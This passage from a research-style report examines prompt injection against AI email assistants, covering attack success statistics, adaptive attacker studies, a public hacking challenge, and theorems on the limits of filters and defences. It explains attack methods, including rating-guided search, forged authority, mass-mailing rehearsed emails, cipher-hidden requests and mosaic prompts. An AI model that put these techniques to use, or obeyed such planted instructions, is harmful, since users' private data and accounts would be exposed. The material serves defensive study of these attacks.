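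The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and the newest small one, GPT-5 Mini, did noticeably better than the rest. The search attack succeeded against it in 75% of cases with no added defence, 69% with Prompt Sandwiching and 47% with Spotlighting. The figures of 95% or more for those defences come from the other three models. The researchers believe a larger budget would have broken GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not test this.

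The rates also aren't comparable between defences, because the researchers followed each defence's original test where they could. The 100% for Circuit Breakers and the 71% for PIGuard come from different tasks with different rules for success. But the results do show that a defence's low score on a fixed list of attacks was almost no guide to how it would fare against someone trying to break that particular defence. This holds for all four types of defence, whether or not they retrain the model.

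Nasr and colleagues' study left out defences in which the agent commits to a list of actions before it reads any untrusted text. They excluded these because injections in most of the chosen scenarios would have been certain to fail, however the attacker worded them.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Even an attacker who learns nothing from failure is more likely to succeed with more tries. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Results for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, show how useful this formula is and where it goes wrong.

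Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, reports from Anthropic's launch chart that attacks on the model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the same figures. Attacks on rival models succeeded more often, reaching 92.0% for Gemini 3 Pro after a hundred tries. The system card, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, shows these results only in charts. According to the card, the security firm Gray Swan ran the test with attacks that skilled people had written in a public arena, choosing ones that had worked on several models.

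If each try has a 4.7% chance p of success, the formula predicts a 38% chance of at least one success in ten tries, which is fairly close to the measured rate. For a hundred tries it predicts 99%, far above the 63% that Gray Swan measured.

The formula fails because it uses the same p for every scenario. A simple model that matches all three measurements well assumes that the attack never succeeds in 37% of scenarios and that each try has a 7.5% chance of success in the rest. The average success rate for a single try is still 4.7%, but after a hundred tries the attacker has succeeded in almost every scenario where success is possible, so more tries add almost nothing.

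A more worrying statistical model also fits the data. In this model, each attempt has a 7.9% chance of succeeding in 59% of the scenarios and a 0.1% chance in the other 41%. The two models' predictions agree up to a hundred attempts and then diverge.

| Tries | Same chance in every scenario | 37% of scenarios never give way | 41% give way once in 1,000 tries | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
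| 10 | 38.2% | 34.1% | 33.5% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% | 62.9% | 63.0% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63.0% | 84.9% | not reported |

So we can't tell from the reported figures whether the remaining scenarios are safe or only slow to break. Earlier jailbreak experiments give some reason to expect that they will break eventually. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports that the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power of the number of tries. A success rate that follows this curve approaches 100% as the number of tries grows. Fitted to the three Opus figures, the curve would reach between 80% and 85% after a thousand tries. This estimate is uncertain because it extends the curve far beyond three data points, and the experiments used other models.

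Attempts within one scenario are also correlated. If ten attacks that all pretend to come from an administrator have failed, an eleventh will probably fail too. Later attempts partly repeat earlier ones, which lowers the benefit of repetition in the same way.

The formula also overestimates the attacker's success in a larger test. Anthropic ran ten different attacks in each of 389 web-browsing scenarios and published the results with Claude Opus 4.6. Against Opus 4.5 with extended reasoning, 6.4% of individual tries succeeded. From that rate, the formula predicts that at least one attack would succeed in 48% of the scenarios, but this happened in only 18.8%.

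Another reason not to apply the 63% directly to the email assistant is that it probably covers jailbreaks and direct attacks by users as well as text planted by outsiders. The later system card counts only planted text and corrects some grading errors, and it gives a figure of 16.5% for Opus 4.5 after a hundred tries. An attacker who could reach the assistant only through someone's inbox would have had a harder time than the chart suggests.

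These tests all used attacks from a fixed collection or a fixed number of separately written attacks, and p depends on who writes them. Anthropic also tested Opus 4.5 on tasks where it operated a computer through the screen. Shade, an automated attacker that adapts to its target, had 200 tries at each goal, and none succeeded when the model used extended reasoning. Anthropic considered the test exhausted and asked Gray Swan for a stronger attacker. The stronger attacker succeeded against the same model on 28.0% of first tries and achieved 78.6% of its goals within 200 tries.

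The percentages in that test are rough, since they are all consistent with only 14 goals. Anthropic also notes that the scenarios were simplified, that the model always encountered the planted text, and that success rates in real use would probably be lower. But the zero and the 78.6% both describe one model doing one kind of task, so the zero reflected how hard the first attacker had searched.

### What an attacker learns from failure

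*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, describes a benchmark that separates the effect of learning from the effect of repetition. It has 21 scenarios, such as a reviewer who must not accept a weak paper and a coding assistant that must not reveal a previous user's password. In each scenario, one language model attacks and another defends. The attacker keeps a record of its earlier attempts and the replies, while the defender starts afresh each time. A contest lasts up to 15 rounds and ends when the attacker first succeeds.

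Three models played both roles, in 945 contests altogether.

| Defending model | Broken in round 1 | Broken within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives slightly higher figures for 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%, which the full paper revises. Success rates were still rising at the fifteenth round, when the researchers stopped to save computing costs.

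The researchers tested whether the extra tries or the record of past ones made the difference by giving some attackers no memory in three scenarios. These attackers still had 15 tries per contest, but all 540 of their tries over 36 contests failed. Attackers with a memory won 13 of 36 contests. The experiment was small, but the gap is too large to put down to chance.

Some of the successes in the main test were mild. In a scenario about support tickets, which produced 30 of the 108 successes, an attack succeeded if the defender included a forbidden referral code in any draft reply, even one addressed to the attacker who had supplied it. The defenders also had no real tools, so no attack actually transferred or deleted anything.

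The averages also hid large differences between models. In the password scenario, attackers beat Opus 4.6 in 9 of 15 contests and each of the other models in one. In one contest, Opus 4.6 refused to give the password and then included it while explaining how to format a connection address. In the paper-reviewing scenario, Gemini accepted forged messages from people in authority in 8 of 15 contests, and the others never did. Larger repeats of both scenarios confirmed the pattern. An attacker who can search can therefore beat a model that is strong on average by finding a situation where it is weak.

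Jain and colleagues then tried a simple remedy on six scenarios, adding a paragraph that told the defender to distrust later additions that contradicted the original material. The attackers' success rate fell from 40.7% to 25.9%. Forged authority stopped working on two scenarios, where successes fell from 13 in 45 contests to none and from 10 to none. In the password scenario, attacks succeeded in 18 of 45 contests both with and without the added paragraph, because they did not rely on contradicting the original material.

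### Attackers with few tries

A real attacker may not get 200 tries, or even 15, because the firm can notice and block someone who keeps sending strange emails. This is the best reason to think that laboratory results overstate the danger, and a public experiment supports it.

In February 2026 a programmer gave an AI agent an email address and invited strangers to make it reveal the contents of a secret file. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with about fifteen lines of security instructions. *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) reports that 1,600 people sent 4,000 emails in three days without success. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) reports that there had been 6,000 attempts by June, still with no leak.

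If every email had the same independent chance of success, 6,000 failures would make a chance above about 1 in 2,000 very unlikely. That is a good result against a large and inventive crowd, but it covers only the emails that this crowd happened to send. Most were single attempts, and Irarrázaval thought that a patient attacker who exchanged twenty messages with the agent would be more dangerous than someone who sent twenty variations at once. After about 500 emails, the agent noted that it was probably the target of a coordinated exercise and began to skip messages that looked like attacks. An assistant that handles ordinary mail would have less reason to be suspicious and couldn't skip messages so freely. Willison took the result as a sign that training now makes these attacks much harder, but still advised against using such an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage.

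The experiment also showed that detecting a high volume of attacks doesn't always help the defender. The flood of emails led Google's fraud detection to suspend the agent's account, which put the agent out of action for three days.

Limiting the number of tries does work against an attacker who has to learn from the live system. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, the median successful search took at least 13 queries for every combination of model and defence, so a firm that cut off each attacker after ten tries would have stopped at least half of those successes. Giving the assistant a memory also helps. In another experiment by Jain and colleagues, attackers won 57.4% of contests when the defender started afresh each round and 31.5% when it could remember earlier rounds. When the researchers rewrote the attacker's instructions to suit a defender with a memory, the attacker won only 14.8%.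 Limits should also be more effective with better models. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, cites a success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for a later Claude model.

But an attacker can do most of the searching where the firm can't see it. Anyone can rent the same model, build a rough copy of the email assistant and run thousands of tries on it. To test whether successful attacks would work again, Jain and colleagues took the messages from 62 successful contests and sent them again, unchanged. The messages worked in 67.2% of trials on the model they had originally beaten and in 11.8% of trials on the other two models. Rehearsal therefore helps most when the attacker knows which model the firm uses. It can also help an attacker who doesn't know, since attacks developed against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials. A rehearsed attack could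 still fail on the firm's own assistant, which has instructions and safeguards that the copy lacks.

The attacker can also spread the tries over many victims. Suppose the rehearsed email has a 0.1% chance of getting a lease forwarded, and the attacker sends it once to each of 5,000 users of the same assistant. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one user loses a document is 99.3%, and the attacker can expect to get about five documents. Each user receives only one strange email. To notice the attack in time, the firm would have to compare messages across all its users' inboxes before the assistants read them.

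## What has been proved about the limits

Only a proof could show that every defence of some kind must fail, because experiments can only show that an attacker broke a particular defence. Since 2023 researchers have published several such theorems about language models. Each depends on assumptions that real models may not meet, and some prove less than the titles of their papers suggest.

### Making an unlikely behaviour likely

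Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one. The probability that the model gives to any text s is then

P(s) = α · P₋(s) + (1 − α) · P₊(s)

Here P₋ is the bad component, P₊ is the good one, and α is the weight of the bad one before any input. The components could reflect different kinds of text in the model's training data, and need not be separate parts of the model.

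Once the model has read a prompt s, the weight of the bad component becomes

α · P₋(s) / [ α · P₋(s) + (1 − α) · P₊(s) ]

If the bad component is much more likely than the good one to produce the prompt, the model will continue the text as the bad component would.

Suppose the email assistant is a mixture of a careful component, which never forwards mail to strangers, and a careless one, which always does so when asked. The careless component starts with a weight of one in a billion. An attacker writes an email in which every sentence is 20 times more likely to come from the careless component than from the careful one.

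| Sentences in the email | Weight of the careless component |
|---|---|
| 0 | one in a billion |
| 4 | 0.016% |
| 6 | 6% |
| 7 | 56% |
| 8 | 96% |

If further training cut the starting weight to one in a billion billion, the attacker would need 14 sentences instead of 7 to pass 50%.

To turn this into a theorem, Wolf and colleagues give every sentence a behaviour score from −1 to 1 and make two assumptions. The average score of the bad component must stay at or below some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. And in text drawn from the bad component, each new sentence must raise the logarithm of P₋(s)/P₊(s) by more than some fixed amount β on average. In the example, β is about 3, the natural logarithm of 20. It follows that some prompt brings the model's average score below γ + ε, for any ε above zero, and that the number of sentences it needs is about

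(1/β) · (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

With the numbers from the example and ε at 0.1, this comes to about eight sentences. The proof uses a prompt drawn from the bad component. The ratio P₋(s)/P₊(s) then grows exponentially with the length of the prompt, so it eventually outweighs any fixed starting weight.

Some common defences only lengthen the prompt an attacker needs. If the firm samples 1,000 replies and sends the best-behaved one, the attacker needs log(1,000)/β more sentences, or between two and three in the example. Under further assumptions, if the prompt starts with a fixed set of good instructions, the attacker must add text in proportion to their length. In a conversation, the model's own good replies strengthen the good component, so the attacker again has to write more.

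The paper's abstract applies the result too broadly, to any behaviour with a nonzero probability. If an assistant ignores everything it reads and misbehaves at random in one sentence out of a trillion, no prompt can make it misbehave more often. The theorem does not apply to this assistant because it has no persistently bad component. Such a component would produce long runs of bad sentences. In this assistant, each additional bad sentence makes a run a trillion times less likely, so the component could not have any fixed weight above zero.

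An assistant like that would be useless, but it shows that the theorem requires the bad behaviour to resemble a character that the model can adopt and stay in. This assumption is plausible for real models, though unproved, if Marks, Lindsey and Olah are right that models learn to simulate many characters.

*TRAP* (2026), a paper on how models leak private data, contains a theorem that needs fewer assumptions. Neither instructions nor training can reduce the chance of a leak to zero as long as software samples from the full vocabulary, because every token has a nonzero probability. The theorem is correct, but it allows for a chance as small as 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to matter in practice. *TRAP* also claims that the chance approaches one as the attack gets longer, but a nonzero starting chance is not enough to prove this.

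Wolf and colleagues also tested their theory on the chat version of Llama 2 13B. They could not extract the model's own bad component, so they fine-tuned a copy to be disagreeable and used it as a stand-in. When they fed sentences from the copy to the ordinary chat model, its behaviour turned bad after about three sentences, close to what the theory predicted. An instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence.

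They also estimated that β was about five times as large for the chat model as for the base model. Safety training may therefore make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt, though the researchers only conjecture this. The number of sentences that worked on Llama 2 is weak evidence about current models.

### Telling trusted text from untrusted text

Prompt injection would be hard to prevent if a model could not always tell where its text came from. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, start from a standard result in statistics. Suppose a classifier sees one vector from inside the model and must decide whether it belongs to trusted or untrusted text, when both are equally likely. The lowest error rate that any classifier can achieve is

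½ · (1 − TV)

TV, the total variation distance between the two distributions of vectors, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of vectors. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. At a distance of 0.98, the best possible classifier is wrong 1% of the time on average. An attacker can raise that error rate by choosing text whose vectors fall in the overlap.

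The formula is sound, but the distance may not be below 1 in a real model. Pant and colleagues prove that it is below 1 for token vectors before the model takes context into account. At that stage, the word "send" has the same vector in an instruction and in an email. Across three tokenizers, between 62% and 82% of the distinct tokens in a collection of system prompts also appeared in users' messages. But by the time the model chooses a tool call, its vectors combine each token with the surrounding text, including the role labels. Pant and colleagues assume, without proof, that the distributions of these vectors overlap.

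Such an overlap is not inevitable when prompts have role labels. In a well-built application, the sender of an email cannot produce a real role marker. A prompt with a sentence under the tool label therefore always differs from a prompt with the same sentence under the user label, and a simple program can tell them apart without error. An overlap can arise only if the model loses this information while processing the prompt.

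Pant and colleagues reply that attackers can forge the markers, but this is possible only in applications that let an email produce them. They also argue that a model with fully separated vectors could not process users' text in the same space as instructions. But two sets can share a space without overlapping, as the odd and even numbers do.

The researchers also ran 300 system prompts and 300 user messages through Llama 3.1 8B and compared the two sets of vectors at five layers, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. It rose from 0.61 at the first layer to 0.91 and then fell to 0.76 at the last, which they interpret as substantial overlap throughout. But this statistic does not measure overlap. Two distributions can have no overlap and still score below the maximum, as when one produces only numbers between 0 and 1 and the other only numbers between 2 and 3. The researchers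 also averaged the vectors over each whole text, and the two collections differed in subject and style as well as in source. The measurement therefore provides little evidence about the vectors from which a model chooses its next action.

The experiments by Ye and colleagues, in which style outweighed role labels, are better evidence that real models confuse sources. But this finding is about how developers trained those models and does not follow from the theorem.

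Pant and colleagues go on to discuss a property they call semantic-faithful control. It requires that a model's decisions to refuse, call a tool or write to memory depend only on what the untrusted text means, not on its encoding. A request in plain English and the same request in a cipher must have the same effect. This property is also different from resistance to prompt injection, because an assistant that forwarded the lease to every stranger who asked, in any wording, would satisfy it.

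Pant and colleagues' main argument is that a single meaning has endlessly many encodings and training covers only finitely many, so good behaviour on the training examples does not guarantee good behaviour on the rest. This is sound, and is essentially the argument from the four premises about the lack of a guarantee. But the last step of their proof goes from "training cannot guarantee this property" to "the property fails", which does not follow. For example, an assistant that refuses everything has the property, because it treats all encodings alike. The theorem therefore supports the conclusion that training provides no guarantee, but not that no trained model could have the property. Pant and colleagues exclude models with built-in separation of instructions and data, as well as systems in which outside software decides on tool calls.

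### Rewriting prompts before the model reads them

A firm could leave the model alone and instead clean up each prompt first. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove a limit on software that does this. Let f(x) measure how badly the model behaves after prompt x, and call x safe if f(x) is below a threshold τ. Let D(x) be the rewritten prompt. Three properties seem desirable:

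- D is continuous, which means that similar prompts have similar rewrites.
- D leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- D is complete, so that f(D(x)) is below τ for every x.

The theorem is that no D can have all three properties if f is continuous, some prompts are safe and others score above τ, and the space of prompts is connected, meaning that it is all in one piece. (The space must also keep distinct points properly apart, which ordinary spaces do.) The proof is short:

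1. Take safe prompts that come closer and closer to some prompt z. D leaves each of them unchanged and is continuous, so it must leave z unchanged too.
2. At least one such z is not itself safe. Otherwise the safe set would contain all its limit points. It also has no edge points of its own, because f is continuous. In a connected space, only the empty set and the whole space have both features, and the safe set is neither.
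3. Since z is the limit of prompts that score below τ, its score cannot be above τ. Since z is not safe, its score cannot be below τ either. So f(z) is exactly τ.
4. D leaves z unchanged, so f(D(z)) is also τ, and D is not complete.

Bhatt and colleagues used the proof assistant Lean to check the whole theory, about 360 theorems. This shows that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe real prompts.

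The basic theorem's conclusion is also very weak. Suppose prompts are numbers from 0 to 1, with f(x) = x and τ = 0.5. Let D leave x unchanged up to 0.5 and replace it with 1 − x above that. This D is continuous, leaves safe prompts alone and turns every prompt above 0.5 into a safe one. It fails only at 0.5, where the score equals the threshold. If the firm sets the threshold at a level where the model's behaviour is still harmless, the failure does no damage, as Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge.

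A stronger theorem shows that a whole region of prompts stays unsafe, but only if f rises steeply compared with how fast D can lower it. In a test on 82 groups of prompts for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, the theorem predicted that 3 groups would stay unsafe. Those 3 did, and so did 65 others. The simulated rewriter was a weak defence, because it moved prompts almost at right angles to the direction that would have made them safer. For GPT-5 Mini, no group scored above the threshold of 0.5, and the theorems did not apply.

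Real prompts also do not form a connected space, because they are strings of tokens with nothing between one string and the next. Bhatt and colleagues give an example with two separate points in which a rewriter has all three properties. They show that a continuous function can always be drawn through a finite set of observed scores, but the troublesome point may then lie between real prompts, where no attacker can reach it.

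For finite sets of prompts, the paper instead proves that a complete rewriter which leaves safe prompts alone must turn two different prompts into the same one. This happens whenever software replaces a malicious email with a blank one. The replacement destroys information, so any attempt to detect the attack has to come before the rewriting, but losing that information does not let the attack succeed.

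Bhatt and colleagues state that their results do not cover safety training, changes to the model's architecture, classifiers that reject prompts, filters on the output or human review. The trilemma therefore does not directly apply to learned preferences.

### Eliminating every escape direction

The refusal-escape theory of Chen and colleagues does concern the model itself. Escape directions are small changes to the input that weaken refusal without reducing perceived harm. Their theorem explains why it may be impossible to remove all of these directions from a model without also changing its answers to harmless requests.

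The proof depends on a property of analytic functions, a class that includes polynomials and exponentials. If two analytic functions agree on any small region, they agree everywhere on the connected region around it. The parts of the model that would have to cancel the escape directions also produce its ordinary answers. They would need to compute a function h near harmful requests to cancel the directions exactly, and a function b near harmless requests to give the intended answers. If these parts compute an analytic function that equals h near harmful requests, it must also equal h near harmless ones. So if h and b are different functions, no setting of the parameters can meet both requirements.

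The word "exactly" is crucial here. No analytic function is exactly 0 for all x below 0 and exactly 1 for all x above 1, but the function 1/(1 + e^(−100(x − 0.5))) is analytic and stays within 10⁻²¹ of those values. Similarly, a model might cancel its escape directions almost completely and keep nearly all of its usefulness. Chen and colleagues accept that this may be enough in practice, and that they have not proved that h and b differ in every real model.

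The assumption also restricts the theorem to regions where the model computes a single smooth function. Some models send each token through only a few of many small networks, and the choice changes abruptly from one input to another. If such a model used different networks for harmful and harmless requests, the proof would not apply to it.

### What filters cannot compute

Other theorems concern filters that inspect a model's inputs or outputs. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) considers filters that judge text by its meaning, which for a computer program is what the program does. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given kind of behaviour, unless all programs have it or none do. A filter therefore cannot correctly sort all possible programs into malicious and harmless ones.

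Strictly, Rice's theorem applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory, as Glukhov and colleagues point out, although checking what real programs do is also difficult. The theorem also rules out only perfect sorting of malicious programs from harmless ones. A filter that blocked every program it could not show to be harmless would let no malicious program through, but it would also block many useful ones.

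Glukhov and colleagues' next argument applies to texts of limited length. A user can ask the model to encrypt its answer, and an encrypted answer is as harmful as the original if the user can decrypt it. For any permitted text and any forbidden one, some reversible code turns the forbidden text into the permitted one. If the model can apply any code, and the user might know this one, then the filter must forbid the permitted text as well. A filter of this kind therefore has to forbid everything or nothing.

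This standard is so strict that it forbids a shopping list because someone might decode it into instructions for a weapon. A firm can accept a looser one. The argument is also weaker for actions than for information. An attacker could use a cipher to hide the contents of the lease from a filter, but the mail software needs a real address, so a check on the recipient would still work.

A user can also get past any filter that judges one conversation at a time if they ask for harmless parts in separate conversations and then assemble them. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt. Ransomware, for example, encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, but a function that encrypts files has many legitimate uses. The user needs to know how the parts fit together, although the model may explain that too.

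*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter can fail because it has less computing time than the model it protects. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which take a long time to solve for everyone except their creator. In a typical puzzle, the solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n. Anyone who knows the prime factors of n can find the answer quickly.

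For example, with r = 2, t = 10 and n = 33, squaring 2 ten times modulo 33 gives 16. Someone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can use a shortcut, which starts by computing (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and dividing 1,024 by 20 leaves a remainder of 4, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. With a very large n and billions of squarings, the shortcut takes only a moment, but nobody knows a quick way to solve the puzzle without the factors.

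In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request with a key that is the solution to a time-lock puzzle. The attacker then has a small language model write an innocent-looking text, using the puzzle and the encrypted request in place of the random numbers that would normally determine its choice of words. Because both look random, the text looks like any other text from that model. The target model recovers the numbers from the text, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter that runs much faster than the target cannot solve the puzzle in time, so it cannot tell this text from an innocent one. The proof applies to any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, provided that such puzzles exist.

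The target in this proof is a model built to look for hidden puzzles and obey what it finds in them. Ball and colleagues admit that this is contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks, such as a 2016 attack that took more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. The theorem shows that no fast filter works for every possible model, but a fast filter might still work for the model a firm uses. A milder version of the problem could arise if a large model understands a cipher or a rare language that a small filter does not.

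Ball and colleagues also prove that some harmful outputs can get past even a filter that has more computing time than the model. In that proof, whether an output is harmful depends on the solution to a hidden puzzle. They note that when harm is easy to recognise, a filter on the output is trivial to build. A stranger's address in a tool call is an example of harm that is easy to recognise.

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), Vassilev, a researcher at NIST, makes the broadest claim, that for any finite set of guardrails, some adversarial prompt will evade them all. The argument adapts the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n bits". For any n, it is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, because only finitely many programs are n bits or shorter. Suppose a checker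 could prove it for one of these prompts. A small program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all proofs until it found a prompt with such a proof, and output that prompt. Apart from a fixed amount of code, this program only needs to store n, which takes about log₂ n bits. For large n, the program is therefore shorter than n bits, which contradicts the proved statement.

There are true statements about forbidden prompts that the checker can never prove. But these statements are about the length of programs, and a guardrail can decide whether to block a prompt without proving anything about program length. For example, if the policy is to block every email with an attachment, simple software can apply it correctly to all emails. Vassilev's proof therefore does not show that some prompt must evade every set of guardrails.

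Proofs about the software around a model can establish guarantees as well as limits. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (November 2026) gives a guarantee for agents that permanently lose access to the tools open to injection as soon as they read untrusted text. The guarantee covers injections that trigger a single tool call on a schedule fixed in advance, and it does not depend on how well the model resists them. The proof assistant Isabelle checked the proofs.

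### Inputs that exist but are too expensive to find

Even a correct proof that some input breaks a model would not show that an attacker could find that input. A file encrypted with a 128-bit key can be opened by anyone who finds the key, but there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys. The file is secure because trying them all at a trillion per second would take about 10¹⁹ years.

A language model could in principle be secure in the same way. For example, an assistant might forward the lease to a stranger only if the email contains one particular 128-bit password, which someone chose at random and then destroyed. An email that would make the assistant break the rule exists, but nobody will ever find it. If the firm could prove that its assistant worked like this, it could rely on the assistant to enforce the rule.

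But searching for a key differs from searching for an email because a wrong key gives no hint of how close it was. A lock with ten dials of ten digits has ten billion combinations. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, a thief can open the lock by trying at most 100 settings. The ratings in the search attack by Nasr and colleagues act like the clicks by showing the attacker which failed attempts came closest.

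Besides proving that a working prompt exists, Wolf and colleagues prove that most sufficiently long prompts drawn from the bad component will work, under a further assumption that limits how much the probability ratio varies. An attacker who can imitate that component therefore barely needs to search for a prompt. The fine-tuned copy of Llama 2 imitated that model's bad component well enough.

Cryptographers have not proved that common ciphers are hard to break. But a cipher is a precisely defined problem, experts have spent years attacking the widely used ones, and the best known attacks give an estimate of how much computation breaking them would take. Nobody has shown anything comparable for a trained language model. No theorem sets a minimum number of attempts an attacker would need, or shows that finding a successful attack email would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe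 is hard. In the work by Ball and colleagues, cryptographic hardness helps the attacker by hiding the harmful request from the filter.

Finding an input that breaks a particular model may still take great effort. Without a proof, the only evidence for this is that attackers have tried and failed, which shows only that the methods they used were not enough. The next method may take much less effort, and the firm cannot calculate in advance how much less.

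## How well the best models of 2026 hold up

The best models of 2026 resist prompt injection far better than those of a year earlier, which is the strongest evidence against pessimism about learned preferences. A firm might reasonably ask why the lack of a guarantee matters if its assistant hardly ever follows a planted instruction.

Most of the figures below come from developers' system cards. The tests differ in how many scenarios and attempts they include, what the attacker knows, and whether other software protects the model. Unless stated otherwise, the figures are for models tested without a guard model or similar safeguard.

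### A competition in hidden attacks

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. The security firm Gray Swan ran it with government institutes and several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Participants had to make an agent do something harmful and hide it from the user.

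In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of one marketing email in the inbox. To win, they must get the assistant to mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether its reply showed any sign of the attack. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents with tools such as email, 15 coding agents, and 8 agents that operate a computer through its screen.

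The attackers knew more than most real attackers would. They could read the whole conversation up to the point where their text appeared, knew which action the agent had to take, and could see how the agent responded to a text before submitting it for judging. But they controlled only one piece of text and could not reply to the agent.

In all, 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Every model failed at least some of the time, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Despite the low rate for Opus 4.5, at least one attack succeeded against it in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, compared with all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

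The rates were also lower because an attack counted as successful only if the agent concealed it from the user. Models such as Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 took the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts, but the agent's reply passed the concealment check in only 24% to 46% of those cases. An attacker who wants a copy of the lease may not care whether the user finds out afterward.

Successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Dziemian and colleagues take this as a sign that even robust models fail under sustained attack. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because they removed only exact duplicates, so a participant who found one good trick could keep succeeding with reworded copies. One group of 63 nearly identical texts, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel, succeeded in 21 scenarios against nine models.

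The researchers then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models. Only 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5, and it resisted all those that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model. The 44 attacks in the collection that had originally beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against the other models. A strong model therefore resists most attacks developed on weaker ones, but attacks developed on the strongest model often work on the others. At least half of the attacks that had beaten a Claude or GPT model beat the same model again when replayed.

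All 13 models date from 2025, and most ran without extended reasoning. Newer models might therefore do much better, and the next results suggest that some do.

### The Gray Swan benchmark

Gray Swan followed the competition with 28 new scenarios, in which people again looked for attacks that would leak private data, destroy files or make unwanted payments. The firm and its partners turned 1,130 attacks that worked across several models into a benchmark. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes a chart comparing models by the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 tries. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the chart's figure for Fable 5.

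| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 tries |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

All the models used extended reasoning. The Claude models had no extra safeguards, while the others ran on their public services, which may have had some, so the comparison may understate Anthropic's lead. A single try succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Attackers succeeded more often with one try against Sol than with 15 tries against Opus 5.

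The small differences near the top of the table probably mean little. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model, yet they score 2.6% and 2.8%. 0.2% of 1,130 attacks is about two, so if Gray Swan tried each attack once, one more success would have noticeably changed Opus 5's score. The gap between Anthropic's models and OpenAI's is far too large to explain this way.

OpenAI's figures also show that results on a developer's own test can be a poor predictor of results on someone else's. GPT-5.6 did far better than GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's hardest test of direct injections, but even its best version barely improved on GPT-5.5 against Gray Swan's planted injections.

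The test also included Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Anthropic warns against comparing Gemini's score with the others because participants had developed attacks directly against that model. The attacks replayed from the earlier competition are a better guide to Google's progress. They worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro. Both Google and OpenAI have released newer models since July.

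A firm that chooses a cheaper model may get less resistance to hidden commands, as with the two weaker versions of GPT-5.6. This matters for an email assistant, which does a lot of simple work. But the gap may be closing. In October, *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported on Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive tasks.

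The benchmark's main weakness is that its attacks are fixed. People wrote them for other models, and nobody rewrote the ones that failed against Opus 5. Anthropic's card therefore also reports three tests with attackers who adapt.

### Attackers who adapt

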